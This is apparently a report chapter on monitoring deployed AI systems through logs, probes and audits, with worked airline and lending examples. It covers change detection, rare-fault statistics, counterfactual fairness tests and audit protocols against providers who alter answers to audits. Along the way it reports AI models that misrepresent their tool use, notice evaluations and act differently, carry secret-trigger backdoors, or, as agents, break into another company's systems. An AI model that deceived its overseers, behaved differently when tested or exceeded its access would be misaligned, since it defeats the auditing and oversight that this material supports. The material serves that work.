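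The delay did not cause the disagreement between rankings, which in a follow-up matched 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. Same-day agreement for four suppliers was between 74% and 88%. A likely reason for the disagreement is that suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. On a server the researchers controlled, disagreement rose from 1.3% when the server was quiet to 10.8% when it was busy, but this does not prove that batching explains the variation on shared services.

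These tests were unusually strict. Many of the solutions in the first study were almost tied, so tiny fluctuations changed their order. In the second study, swapping any two of the ten candidates counted as a failure, but the top choice stayed the same in 95 of the 100 repeats.

A monitor that treated every changed ranking as a sign of a new model would raise about 20 false alarms per 100 ranking probes. It should first measure how much the answers vary within a day, and repeat the measurement on several days. In a five-day repetition, same-day agreement ranged from 78% to 82.5%, and nothing Zhu and Zhang recorded beforehand distinguished the day with the lowest agreement. System fingerprints did not help either, since OpenAI answers with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often than answers with different ones.

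Combining several answers to each probe reduces the noise. In a simulation based on the measured variation, combined rankings matched 94% of the time with three calls each and 98% with five.

A remote model judge can vary or change in the same way. If the airline's judge suddenly flags twice as many conversations, the judge may have changed rather than the assistant. The airline can check by having the judge rescore a fixed set of stored conversations.

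Chauvin and colleagues use this instability to detect changes. They look for *border inputs*, short prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so the model alternates between them even at temperature zero. A small change to the weights usually makes the model favour one of the words. They sampled up to five such prompts three times a day on 53 services for 23 days and found eight shifts that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. One matched a supplier's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Even hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service.

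In laboratory tests, the method often detected a single step of additional training, so an alarm is weak evidence that the change matters to customers.

### What to do after an alarm

A detected change is a reason to run a new compliance test, but it is not enough to support a finding of violation. Wang and colleagues warn that a positive result does not prove substitution or misconduct, because the supplier's settings can also affect tool choices. The airline should repeat the change test with new answers, ask the supplier what it changed, and rerun the payment and fare-code probes on the assistant that customers now use. For a lender in Earnest's position, a model update already triggers new fair-lending tests, and a change test could reveal an update that a vendor never announced.

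After the model changes, an earlier test result still holds for the old version. A claim that relied only on that result can't be decided for the period after the change without new probes or evidence from the logs. If the last check without an alarm was on Monday and the alarm came on Thursday, reviewers can start with the conversations since Monday.

The airline still needs to run its compliance tests on a schedule, because the absence of an alarm does not show that the model still complies. The model may have changed too little for the change-detection test to notice, or it may no longer comply even though it has not changed.

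## What logging and probing can each detect

If a test customer types "that sounds nice" and an airline's booking assistant charges the card, the result contradicts any claim that the assistant never charges without confirmation. It doesn't show that a real customer has been charged this way. A complete log for November can show what happened to customers that month, but not what the assistant would have done with a request that nobody made.

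The table compares the two methods for each type of policy. Its entries hold only if the records are authentic.

| Policy | Logs | Probes | What neither method reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single event:** no message discloses a fare code | One message with a code contradicts the claim. A complete log without any supports it for that period. | One reply with a code contradicts a claim that the assistant never discloses them. Clean replies support the claim only for the situations tested. | Situations that neither customers nor testers have tried |
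| **Order of events:** no charge before confirmation | A charge with no match in a complete button log contradicts the claim. A match for every charge on a complete list supports it. | One unconfirmed charge to a test customer contradicts a "never" claim. Clean results cover only the scripts and conversation lengths tested. | Whether customers understood what they confirmed |
| **Statistical:** approval rates within four-fifths | The decision records can contradict or support the claim for any group with enough applicants. | Invented applications can do neither, because they don't represent the real applicants. | People whom the lender discouraged from applying |
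| **Counterfactual:** the college must not change the decision | Two matching applicants from different colleges with different decisions contradict the claim. Logs cannot support it. | One pair with different decisions contradicts the claim if the software is deterministic. Agreement supports it for similar applications. | The credit history the same person would have had after attending another college |
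| **Interpretation:** no reply discloses identifying information | A reader can find violations and, with known error rates, put a limit on how many remain. | The same, but the monitor invented the passenger and knows which details identify her. | Whether some stranger's private knowledge would identify a real passenger |

Organisations rely mostly on logs. Naveed and colleagues report that compliance monitoring in production uses rule-based checks and log inspection, which suit the rules about events much better than the counterfactual rule.

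### The chance of catching a rare fault

Many violations happen only after a particular input. Suppose the booking assistant sometimes skips the confirmation step when a customer pays with a gift voucher and then switches currency. This combination is the fault's *trigger*. Write p for the share of real conversations that contain the trigger, q for the chance of a violation when it occurs, and s for the chance that the log records the violation and a checker or reviewer recognises it. Each conversation then reveals the fault with probability pqs. If conversations are independent and the fault stays the same, the chance that N logged conversations reveal it at least once is:

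logs: 1 − (1 − pqs)^N

For n probes, the formula uses r, the share of probes that contain the trigger, instead of p:

probes: 1 − (1 − rqs)^n

Suppose p is one in a million, q is 0.5 and s is 0.8. In 100,000 logged conversations, about a month's worth for this airline, the chance of finding the fault is about 4%. If a tester suspects that vouchers cause trouble and writes 1,000 probes about them, 1% of which include a currency switch, the chance is about 98%. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, the airline would need about 750 such probes or 7.5 million logged conversations, which would take nearly seven years to collect.

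If q and s are equal, probing does better than logging whenever rn is greater than pN. In this example, the 1,000 probes would do as well as the log even if only one probe in 10,000 contained the trigger.

But if nobody thinks of combining vouchers with a currency switch, r is 0, and so is the chance of finding the fault by probing, however many probes the tester sends. The log is then more likely to reveal the fault, with a 4% chance.

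OpenAI found a fault of this unanticipated kind in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how GPT-5.1 began using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They later measured this in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. At that rate, a log of 10,000 conversations would have a 97% chance of containing at least one example, although someone would still have to recognise it.

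Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that, in the worst case, a tester gains nothing by choosing each test based on earlier answers. That case assumes triggers are scattered among the inputs without any pattern, but real faults often leave clues that an adaptive tester can follow up. For example, an assistant that mishandles vouchers after a currency switch may also quote a wrong balance for other vouchers.

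Operators can also use probes to forecast faults too rare to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability rose predictably with the number of queries, so they could make forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An airline with 3,000 test conversations could in principle forecast faults across 3 million conversations, if customers' requests resemble the tests.

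### Can logs alone settle a counterfactual rule?

The lender has promised that an applicant's college will not affect its decisions. The argument that its logs cannot settle whether it keeps this promise has three premises:

1. The log contains one decision for each applicant, made with the applicant's real college.
2. The promise concerns the decision the same applicant would have received with a different college.
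3. Two models can agree on every logged application and still differ on the altered ones.

Suppose every applicant from one college earns less than $30,000 and nobody else does. A model that refuses applicants earning less than $30,000 would produce the same logs as a model that refuses applicants from that college, though only the second model breaks the promise.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains that a shop's past sales figures alone cannot show what would happen if it doubled its price, because customers would react to the change. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to answer such questions about the effect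 of a change.

Each premise can be disputed. The log may contain more than one decision for some people, such as an applicant who entered the wrong college and applied again. If the auditor also has the model's formula, as with a hand-built scorecard like Earnest's, the auditor can calculate the altered decision without a second application, but is then using the model as well as the log.

A *natural experiment* can substitute for the missing comparison. Suppose the lender updates its table of college default rates on 1 July, and one college's rate jumps from 4% to 9%. If approvals of that college's applicants fall overnight while approvals of other applicants don't, the new rate is the likely cause. This is good evidence, provided the college's applicants in early July resembled those in late June. It covers only the colleges whose rates changed.

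Near-identical applicants raise a more serious objection. In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that stores every decision and compares each new input with the earlier ones. It raises an alarm if a similar input received a different output, and lists all such cases for a person to review. The comparison took at most a few seconds per decision, even for models with over 350 million parameters. If the lender's software is deterministic, different decisions for two applicants who differ only in college are enough to contradict the lender's promise.

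Logs can show that a model violates a counterfactual rule, but they can't support the claim that it complies. Gupta and colleagues prove that a run of decisions without a conflicting pair doesn't show that the model treats all similar inputs alike, since two similar people whom it would treat differently may never have applied.

Matching pairs may also be scarce. Suppose the chance that two random applicants match in everything except college is one in 10 million. The lender's 10,000 applications form about 50 million pairs, so about five would match. A looser definition of a match would produce more matches but weaker evidence, because applicants whose incomes differ by $100 can fall on opposite sides of a legitimate cut-off.

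Sending the system a matched pair of probes is a more direct way to answer the question. Medicine has no equivalent because, as Pearl observes, nobody can re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it.

### Can probes alone give a violation rate?

The violation rate depends partly on how often customers create the situation in question, and probe results contain no information about that.

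Suppose two airlines use the same assistant, and probes at both show that it mishandles half of all voucher payments. If customers pay by voucher in 10% of one airline's conversations and 0.1% of the other's, the violation rates are 5% and 0.05% of conversations.

If the assistant breaks a rule at most 1% of the time in every possible situation, its overall rate of violations cannot exceed 1%, whatever customers do. But probes cannot establish that the 1% limit holds in every possible situation.

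The monitor could also take its probes from real use, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a model that OpenAI was about to release write the next reply. A model judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and they used the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often it would occur after release.

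Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Results from prompts that had caused misbehaviour before were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for the calculator fault, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 but actually occurred at 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test and live environments, not to the choice of conversations.

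This method can estimate a rate, but its probes come from the provider's logs, so it isn't an exception to the argument. Outsiders can instead use public conversations such as WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. WildChat is also a log of real use, although its users were talking to older models.

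### Three hard cases

**A lender with no applicants from one group.** Suppose a lender's model would refuse everyone from group C, but nobody from that group has applied. The group's approval rate is zero divided by zero, so the four-fifths check can't be calculated. In the detection formula, p is 0. The monitor can find the fault by probing the model with invented applications, or with real ones from another lender's customers. Probing can't show why nobody from group C applied. Perhaps the lender advertised elsewhere, or people had heard that applying was pointless. To find out, the lender would need to examine its marketing or survey people who never applied.

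**A rule broken only late in long conversations.** Suppose the assistant starts ignoring the confirmation rule after 60 messages. Test conversations of up to eight exchanges, the limit Mishra and colleagues used for PROBE, would never reach this point, so r is 0. If one real conversation in 2,000 passes 60 messages and a fifth of those end in an unconfirmed charge, a month's 90,000 conversations contain about nine violations.

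Whether the airline notices these violations depends on s, the share of them that the checker recognises. At s = 0.8, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. At s = 0.05, it is 36%. Such a drop is plausible, because Alamdari and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart in a log. A program that tracks the order of events avoids this problem. The airline can also have a test copy of the assistant continue a logged conversation after its first 60 messages, which saves writing a 60-message script.

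**Harm that appears only downstream.** Suppose the assistant sells connections that meet the airline's minimum time, but passengers who use wheelchairs keep missing the second flight. Each trace contains a correct fare, a confirmation and a successful charge. A probe would produce the same trace, and the monitor would cancel the booking before anyone flew. To find the harm, the airline has to link bookings to boarding records over several months. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the correct labels needed to check a deployed system are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Once the airline understands the problem, it can write a rule about connection times for these passengers, and both logging and probing can check that rule.

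Omissions are also hard to find in a record. In AI-drafted court documents, which James Bryan Williams discusses in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a reader can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the text points to a controlling precedent that the model missed. The only way to find it is to redo the research. Omissions are easier to find with probes because the monitor can decide in advance what a correct answer must contain. For example, if a test applicant's only weakness is a recent default, a refusal letter that doesn't mention the default is wrong.

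### Using logs to choose and build probes

A log of 100,000 conversations has about a 9.5% chance of containing the voucher-and-currency trigger. Replaying every conversation five times would raise the chance of catching the fault from 4% to about 9%, because the assistant would have more opportunities to fail and the checker more opportunities to detect the failure. Further exact replays could not raise it above 9.5%, because they help only if the log contains the trigger.

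The airline can do better by using the logs to choose what to test. If voucher payments fail unusually often or generate many complaints, a tester can try vouchers in combination with everything else a customer might do. Clues like these could raise r from 0 to 1%.

Replaying logged inputs with one change also gives an estimate of how often the system breaks a counterfactual rule in real use. If the lender resubmits last quarter's 10,000 applications with different colleges and 300 decisions change, the swap changed the outcome for 3% of its real applicants. Invented applications would not give this percentage, and the lender has to resubmit the real ones to find out which decisions change.

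Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, used this design to test four small open language models as mortgage underwriters. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model assessed every application twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area.

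Three of the four models refused the original version significantly more often than the altered one. The largest gap was for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Instructions to avoid bias did not consistently narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made almost the same decisions on both versions. But when it refused both, it gave significantly more reasons for the original version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and group. A monitor that compared only decisions would have missed this difference, which matters to a lender whose policy requires accurate reasons for each refusal.

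The sample contained only applications that lenders had already refused, so the percentages are not estimates for mortgage applicants in general. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share outright, which a real lender's system might not do. The swap could slightly change the neighbourhood's relative income, so some of the smallest gaps may reflect income.

Conversations are harder to replay than applications. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) resubmitted the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names. They explain that a whole conversation can't be replayed because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else. They found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall, but in more than 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote stories. An airline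 can test later parts of a conversation by keeping everything up to the customer's latest message, changing one detail in that message, and checking only the next reply.

Tool calls also make replay difficult, because a replayed conversation must not charge a real card and the fares in the log may no longer exist. For replays of coding work, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model then compared real and imitated runs, and at first it mistook the imitation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the imitator could consult the original conversation, the code files, past tool results and read-only versions of network services.

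A monitor can also create the altered inputs while the system is in use. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes software that checks each decision for unfair treatment as it happens and informs the person overseeing the system. If the lender logged these results, it could later see which groups the system treats unfairly most often, even if the model never receives data on group membership. The paper demonstrates the monitor only on a toy example.

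### Testing the log with known violations

The detection formula for logs requires a value for s, which the airline can estimate with a *seeded test*. The monitor deliberately causes some violations and counts how many the log captures and the checker flags. These violations have to pass through the live system, because placing invented traces directly in the log would test only the checker and the reviewers, not the recording.

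A well-behaved assistant won't produce violations on request, so the airline could set up test accounts where the software skips the confirmation step. The following result is invented.

| Stage | Unconfirmed test charges |
|---|---|
| Made, according to the card processor | 50 |
| Recorded in the assistant's log | 48 |
| Flagged by the checker | 40 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 38 |

The estimate of s is 38 out of 50, or 76%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 86%. The checker missed eight charges, the log two and the reviewer two, so the checker is the place to start improving the process.

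If the checker scans 100,000 real conversations and reviewers confirm no violations, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the violation rate at about one in 33,000, assuming the checker detects every violation. With the estimated s of 76%, the bound rises to about one in 25,000.

Testing a monitor requires a way to identify violations that doesn't depend on the monitor. When Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with scripted attacks, they used a separate procedure to check the events that C-Trace had let through for the forbidden behaviour. This procedure did not use C-Trace's rules, so a mistake in those rules could not hide a missed violation. For each dialogue, they also recorded whether C-Trace had blocked the attack or the agent had declined by itself. This matters because an attack that the agent declines provides no evidence about the monitor.

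Seeded tests cover only the faults and routes the monitor thought to include. Fifty charges made through the chat window don't show whether the log would record a charge made through the airline's web server. The 76% is also probably too high for violations nobody anticipated, because the checker's developers didn't have them in mind.

### What remains unknown about untested inputs

A black-box monitor sees only a finite number of inputs and outputs, whether they come from logs or probes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, points out that a tester cannot distinguish two systems that behave identically in every tested interaction, even if they behave differently elsewhere. More tests rule out more possibilities but always leave some. Santos-Grueiro still considers testing useful for finding violations and describing how a system behaves within the tested range.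 Separately, some systems may behave differently because they are being tested.

How much remains unknown after probing depends on what the monitor knows about the system's structure. Suppose the monitor knows that the lender's score is a sum of 20 weighted variables plus a constant, and can see the scores. Then it can calculate the weights and the constant from 21 well-chosen test applications, and use them to predict any future applicant's score. A language model has no such simple formula, so even 21,000 test conversations would not determine its responses to others.

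Very rare failures may escape even large tests. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling conversations in which failures are likely and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling, which helps only if someone knows which conversations those are.

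Srivastava describes an extreme case in which the trigger depends on a secret code. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of outside testing would find the trigger, but anyone with the code could set it off. A log could record the message once someone used the code, though possibly only after the harm was done. Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance requires safeguards beyond black-box tests, including design constraints, inspection of model internals and monitoring during use.

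The airline could enforce the payment rule with a fairly simple design constraint, by having its payment software refuse any charge that lacks a one-time code from the "Confirm and pay" button. An untested message to the assistant could then cause an unconfirmed charge only if that software also failed, and the software is much easier to test than every possible conversation. Such a barrier is harder to build for a rule like "discloses no identifying information", because the assistant needs passengers' details to make their bookings.

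## When test inputs receive special treatment

A probe is informative only if the system treats it the same way as an identical input from a customer. If the lender's software made fairer decisions on test applications than on real ones, a clean result on the matched pairs would not show that the software treats real applicants fairly.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that turned the emission controls fully on only during official tests. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving, so repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the violation.

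The discovery came from measurements on the road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a nonprofit research group had commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel models. The results led regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done after they demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB.

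Some AI models can tell when someone is evaluating them, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that they may then behave differently than they would in use.

### Why one source of answers is not enough

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a regulator who can question a company only through an interface that the company runs for audits. Applied to the lender, their argument is:

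1. The lender knows which applications are tests and that the regulator will calculate the ratio of approval rates.
2. The lender can return any answers it likes.
3. Some set of answers meets the four-fifths threshold. (If none did, every lender would fail and the test would be useless.)
4. A lender that breaks the policy can therefore return the same answers as a lender that obeys it.
5. A regulator who sees nothing else must reach the same verdict on both.

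More queries don't help, just as a longer log could not show that nothing had been left out. The paper also gives a formula for the share of altered answers beyond which the regulator can no longer detect violations. As printed, the formula always gives a negative share, but the argument above does not depend on it.

The argument depends on three premises, each of which can fail. First, the company must be able to identify the probes, which is easy on an interface that only auditors use but harder when testers apply like anyone else. Second, it must be free to choose its answers, but it has less freedom if the auditor knows enough to recognise an implausible one. Third, the regulator must have nothing to compare the answers with, but real applicants have refusal letters and a card processor has its own list of charges.

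### Probes drawn from ordinary traffic

If probes look exactly like ordinary inputs in everything the system can observe, the system cannot treat them differently on average. A weaker guarantee holds if they look nearly the same. Suppose a guesser sees either a probe or a customer's input, with equal chances, and the best possible guesser is right a share a of the time. Then:

|violation rate on probes − violation rate on ordinary inputs| ≤ 2a − 1

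If a is 55%, the two rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit might be acceptable for a fault that affects half of all voucher payments, but it is useless for one that affects one conversation in 2,000. An auditor can also measure only the guessers it has tried, not the best possible one.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read transcripts and decide whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. For replayed conversations, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values for real conversations. That is much closer than traditional tests came. However, GPT-5.2 both wrote the replies and judged the transcripts, and another model might notice differences it missed.

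Good probes may still arouse some suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if test tasks match deployment tasks, any suspicion the tasks themselves cause should arise about equally often in both settings. The results would then still represent ordinary use. Suspicion caused by an artificial test environment would remain a problem.

An outside auditor without the provider's logs may do better to look for a second source of answers.

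### Comparing answers with a second source

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turn the comparison that exposed Volkswagen into a statistical test. The regulator collects real decisions from a source the company cannot tailor to the audit, such as letters applicants share. It then submits the same applications through the official interface and counts how often the decisions differ.

Even an honest lender would produce some mismatches, perhaps because an applicant copied a figure wrongly. Let q be the mismatch rate for an honest lender and γ the share of answers that a dishonest one alters. The mismatch rate becomes:

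γ(1 − q) + (1 − γ)q

Suppose q is 6% and the regulator compares 200 decisions. An honest lender would produce about 12 mismatches, with less than a 5% chance of producing 19 or more. If the lender had altered 10% of its answers, the regulator would expect about 30 mismatches and have about a 99% chance of seeing at least 19.

The regulator has to estimate q from independent data. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company can influence the estimate, it can make altered answers look like ordinary noise, and the test then detects the alterations no more often than it raises false alarms. The second source must also be genuine.

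They tested the method in a simulation with US census data. The model gave women favourable predictions at 0.24 times the rate for men, but appeared to meet the four-fifths threshold once the simulated company altered 32% of the relevant answers. The auditor matched records by guessing each person's gender from their first name, which was right 94.2% of the time. It used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks and detected the alteration 70% of the time. The formula above gives almost 100% for these figures, so the 70% is only a rough guide.

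Cross-checks also use up queries that could have measured fairness. In the setting that detected the alteration every time, the margin of error on the fairness estimate was 57%.

During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Interfaces can differ unintentionally, so a mismatch doesn't prove special treatment, but it is a reason to demand an explanation, as regulators did with Volkswagen.

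Logs can be the second source if an independent record confirms them. Suppose the airline's probes never produce an unconfirmed charge, but the card processor's list and a complete button log show several in similar real conversations. Then the probes probably don't represent what customers experience.

Several outside auditors can also pool their answers, but one of them might secretly work for the provider. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses this by comparing each auditor's new reports with that auditor's own history rather than with other auditors' reports, so an honest auditor with unusual results isn't penalised.

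### Knowing which answers are plausible

An auditor without a second source may still know roughly what honest answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) gives the auditor a set of cases with known outcomes, which for the lender could be past borrowers who did or didn't repay. The auditor submits these cases, compares the groups' approval rates, and counts how often the answers disagree with the outcomes. Equal approval rates with too many disagreements suggest that someone has altered the answers.

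The auditor must keep the test set private, because a provider that knew the test inputs could choose answers that were both equal across groups and close to the known outcomes.

Even with a private set, the chance of detection depends on two distances. The first, τ, is the largest distance from the known outcomes that the auditor accepts. The second, δ, is the distance from those outcomes to the nearest set of answers that treats the groups equally. Detection is certain if δ equals τ and impossible if δ is zero. When δ is zero, the known outcomes are already equal across groups, so altered answers look plausible. The proof assumes that an honest model always falls within τ of the known outcomes, and that every model within that distance is equally likely.

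The researchers measured how large a gap between groups a provider could hide. They used models that classified celebrity photos or predicted employment from Minnesota census data, with audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. For smile recognition, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings, a provider could hide some unfairness however many cases the auditor used.

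Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict limit. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so an auditor of the lender should expect the weaker result.

### Hiding which answers count

A provider may know that an audit is under way without knowing which answers the auditor will use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report to show why this matters. Reuters found that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators ran in its public ad library and deleted the scam ads those searches would have shown.

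Their protocol, called an *oblivious audit*, has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 applications.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends a cryptographic digest, which prevents it from changing the answers later.
3. The auditor picks 400 at random and fetches those answers by *private information retrieval*, a technique for looking up database entries without letting the database's owner learn which ones.
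4. The auditor calculates the gap in approval rates from the 400 answers.

A provider can no longer adjust only the answers that count. It would have to alter enough of the whole candidate set to pass whichever 400 the auditor drew. To catch this, the auditor includes *canaries*, cases whose true answers it has learned from another source. If the provider altered a share s of the answers and failed to recognise each canary with probability u, the chance that k canaries expose at least one alteration is:

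1 − (1 − u × s)^k

For an audit of racial disparity in the COMPAS data, Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding the audited cases raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries, and from 11% to 21% with five. In a collection of social-media posts where the smaller language group made up 8% of the candidate set, hiding the cases raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%, even with 50 canaries, because a provider could mask the small disparity by altering very few answers.

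These figures come from the formula, not from observed attempts at deception, and they are probably too optimistic. The theorem behind them gives a number of altered answers that is enough to pass, but fewer might also work. A rough calculation with ordinary sampling error puts the COMPAS figure nearer 75% than 90%.

The cryptography adds little delay, with look-ups taking between about a millisecond and four seconds depending on the size of the database. A more serious limitation is that the provider still knows the candidate set and could treat all of it specially, so the protocol needs both a representative set and canaries with reliable answers.

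### Flexible models and the case for deeper access

Even truthful answers may not be enough if the provider can change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the provider must keep the answers it gave during the audit but may change all the others. They ask how widely the gap in approval rates, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, could still vary. For a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, the width of the remaining range is:

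2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

Testing 10% of each group would leave a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. No way of choosing cases can do better than random sampling that takes the same numbers from each group. A simple scorecard is much easier to audit because a few test applications can reveal its weights.

In experiments with four model families on three datasets, models with greater *capacity* (the ability to fit arbitrary patterns) were harder to audit. Choosing the version that was hardest to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the two larger datasets, though, the versions an honest provider would choose for accuracy were generally easy to audit. The experiments used small models for tabular data, but the proof covers any sufficiently flexible model. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to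 send queries.

Whether deeper access helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to tell whether a reported answer belonged to the input the auditor had sent. They used 1,500 small classifiers. With only yes-or-no predictions, the detectors' AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11. The resulting average was only about 0.69, which is better than chance but still unreliable.

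For estimating a fairness gap, however, more internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was large enough to use them.

Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. The concern is reasonable, since Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have extracted training data and copied models with only ordinary query access. But confidentiality can also make an investigation very narrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

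A regulator who only wants to measure the lender's approval rates should therefore ask for more queries and a second source before asking for the model's internals. A regulator who suspects that test inputs receive special treatment has a better reason to ask for the internals, and limited access may be enough. When Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models, access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the detectors generalised poorly. With full access and the most data, their average AUC was 0.99 for the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 for other kinds.

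*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) explains that a developer may train several models and select one for reasons it does not disclose. An auditor with the developer's code and training data could reproduce the selected model by retraining it, but this would not reveal those reasons, so the auditor would also need records of the models the developer rejected.

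## Monitoring as audit and assurance evidence

A card processor might refuse to let the airline's assistant charge cards until someone outside the airline has checked its confirmation records. The processor is asking for *assurance*, in which an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, examines a matter and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants have detailed rules about the evidence such a conclusion needs, and computer auditors have decades of experience copying records from live systems and sending test transactions through them.

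### The terms a monitor's output has to fit

The general rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for assurance on matters other than past financial information. It remains in use for everything except sustainability reports, which now have their own standard, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). The table applies the main terms of ISAE 3000 to the airline's claim about its November charges.

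| Term | Meaning | In the airline's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever is responsible for the thing under examination | The airline |
| Underlying subject matter | The thing under examination | The card charges that the assistant started in November |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | Version 2 of the payment policy |
| Subject matter information | The result of applying the criteria | The airline's statement that a valid confirmation preceded every charge |
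| Misstatement | A difference between that result and the correct one, including an omission | An unconfirmed charge that the statement leaves out |
| Intended users | The people expected to use the report | The card processor |

A misstatement differs from a violation. If the assistant made 24 unconfirmed charges and the airline reports all 24, the airline has broken its policy but its statement is accurate.

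Before accepting the work, the practitioner must decide whether the criteria are suitable. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. "Treat all applicants fairly" would not be a suitable criterion because it describes an expectation too vaguely.

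Zhao and colleagues' test of an auditable claim does not cover materiality, sampling or the auditor's independence, which a professional engagement must also address.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Evidence must be *sufficient* in quantity and *appropriate*, meaning relevant and reliable. The IAASB warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. A million entries from the assistant's own log cannot replace the card processor's list for checking whether the log is complete.

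The standard gives some rules of thumb about reliability, all with exceptions. Evidence from outside the organisation is generally more reliable, which favours the processor's list. Internal evidence is more reliable when the controls over it work, so the assistant's log is stronger evidence if the practitioner has tested who can switch off the recording. Evidence the practitioner obtains directly is better than evidence obtained by asking, so a probe the practitioner sends is better than an engineer's description of how the assistant behaves.

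That advantage disappears if the system treats probes differently from other inputs. Practitioners already take a related precaution. The IAASB warns that discussing detailed procedures with the organisation can make those procedures too predictable.

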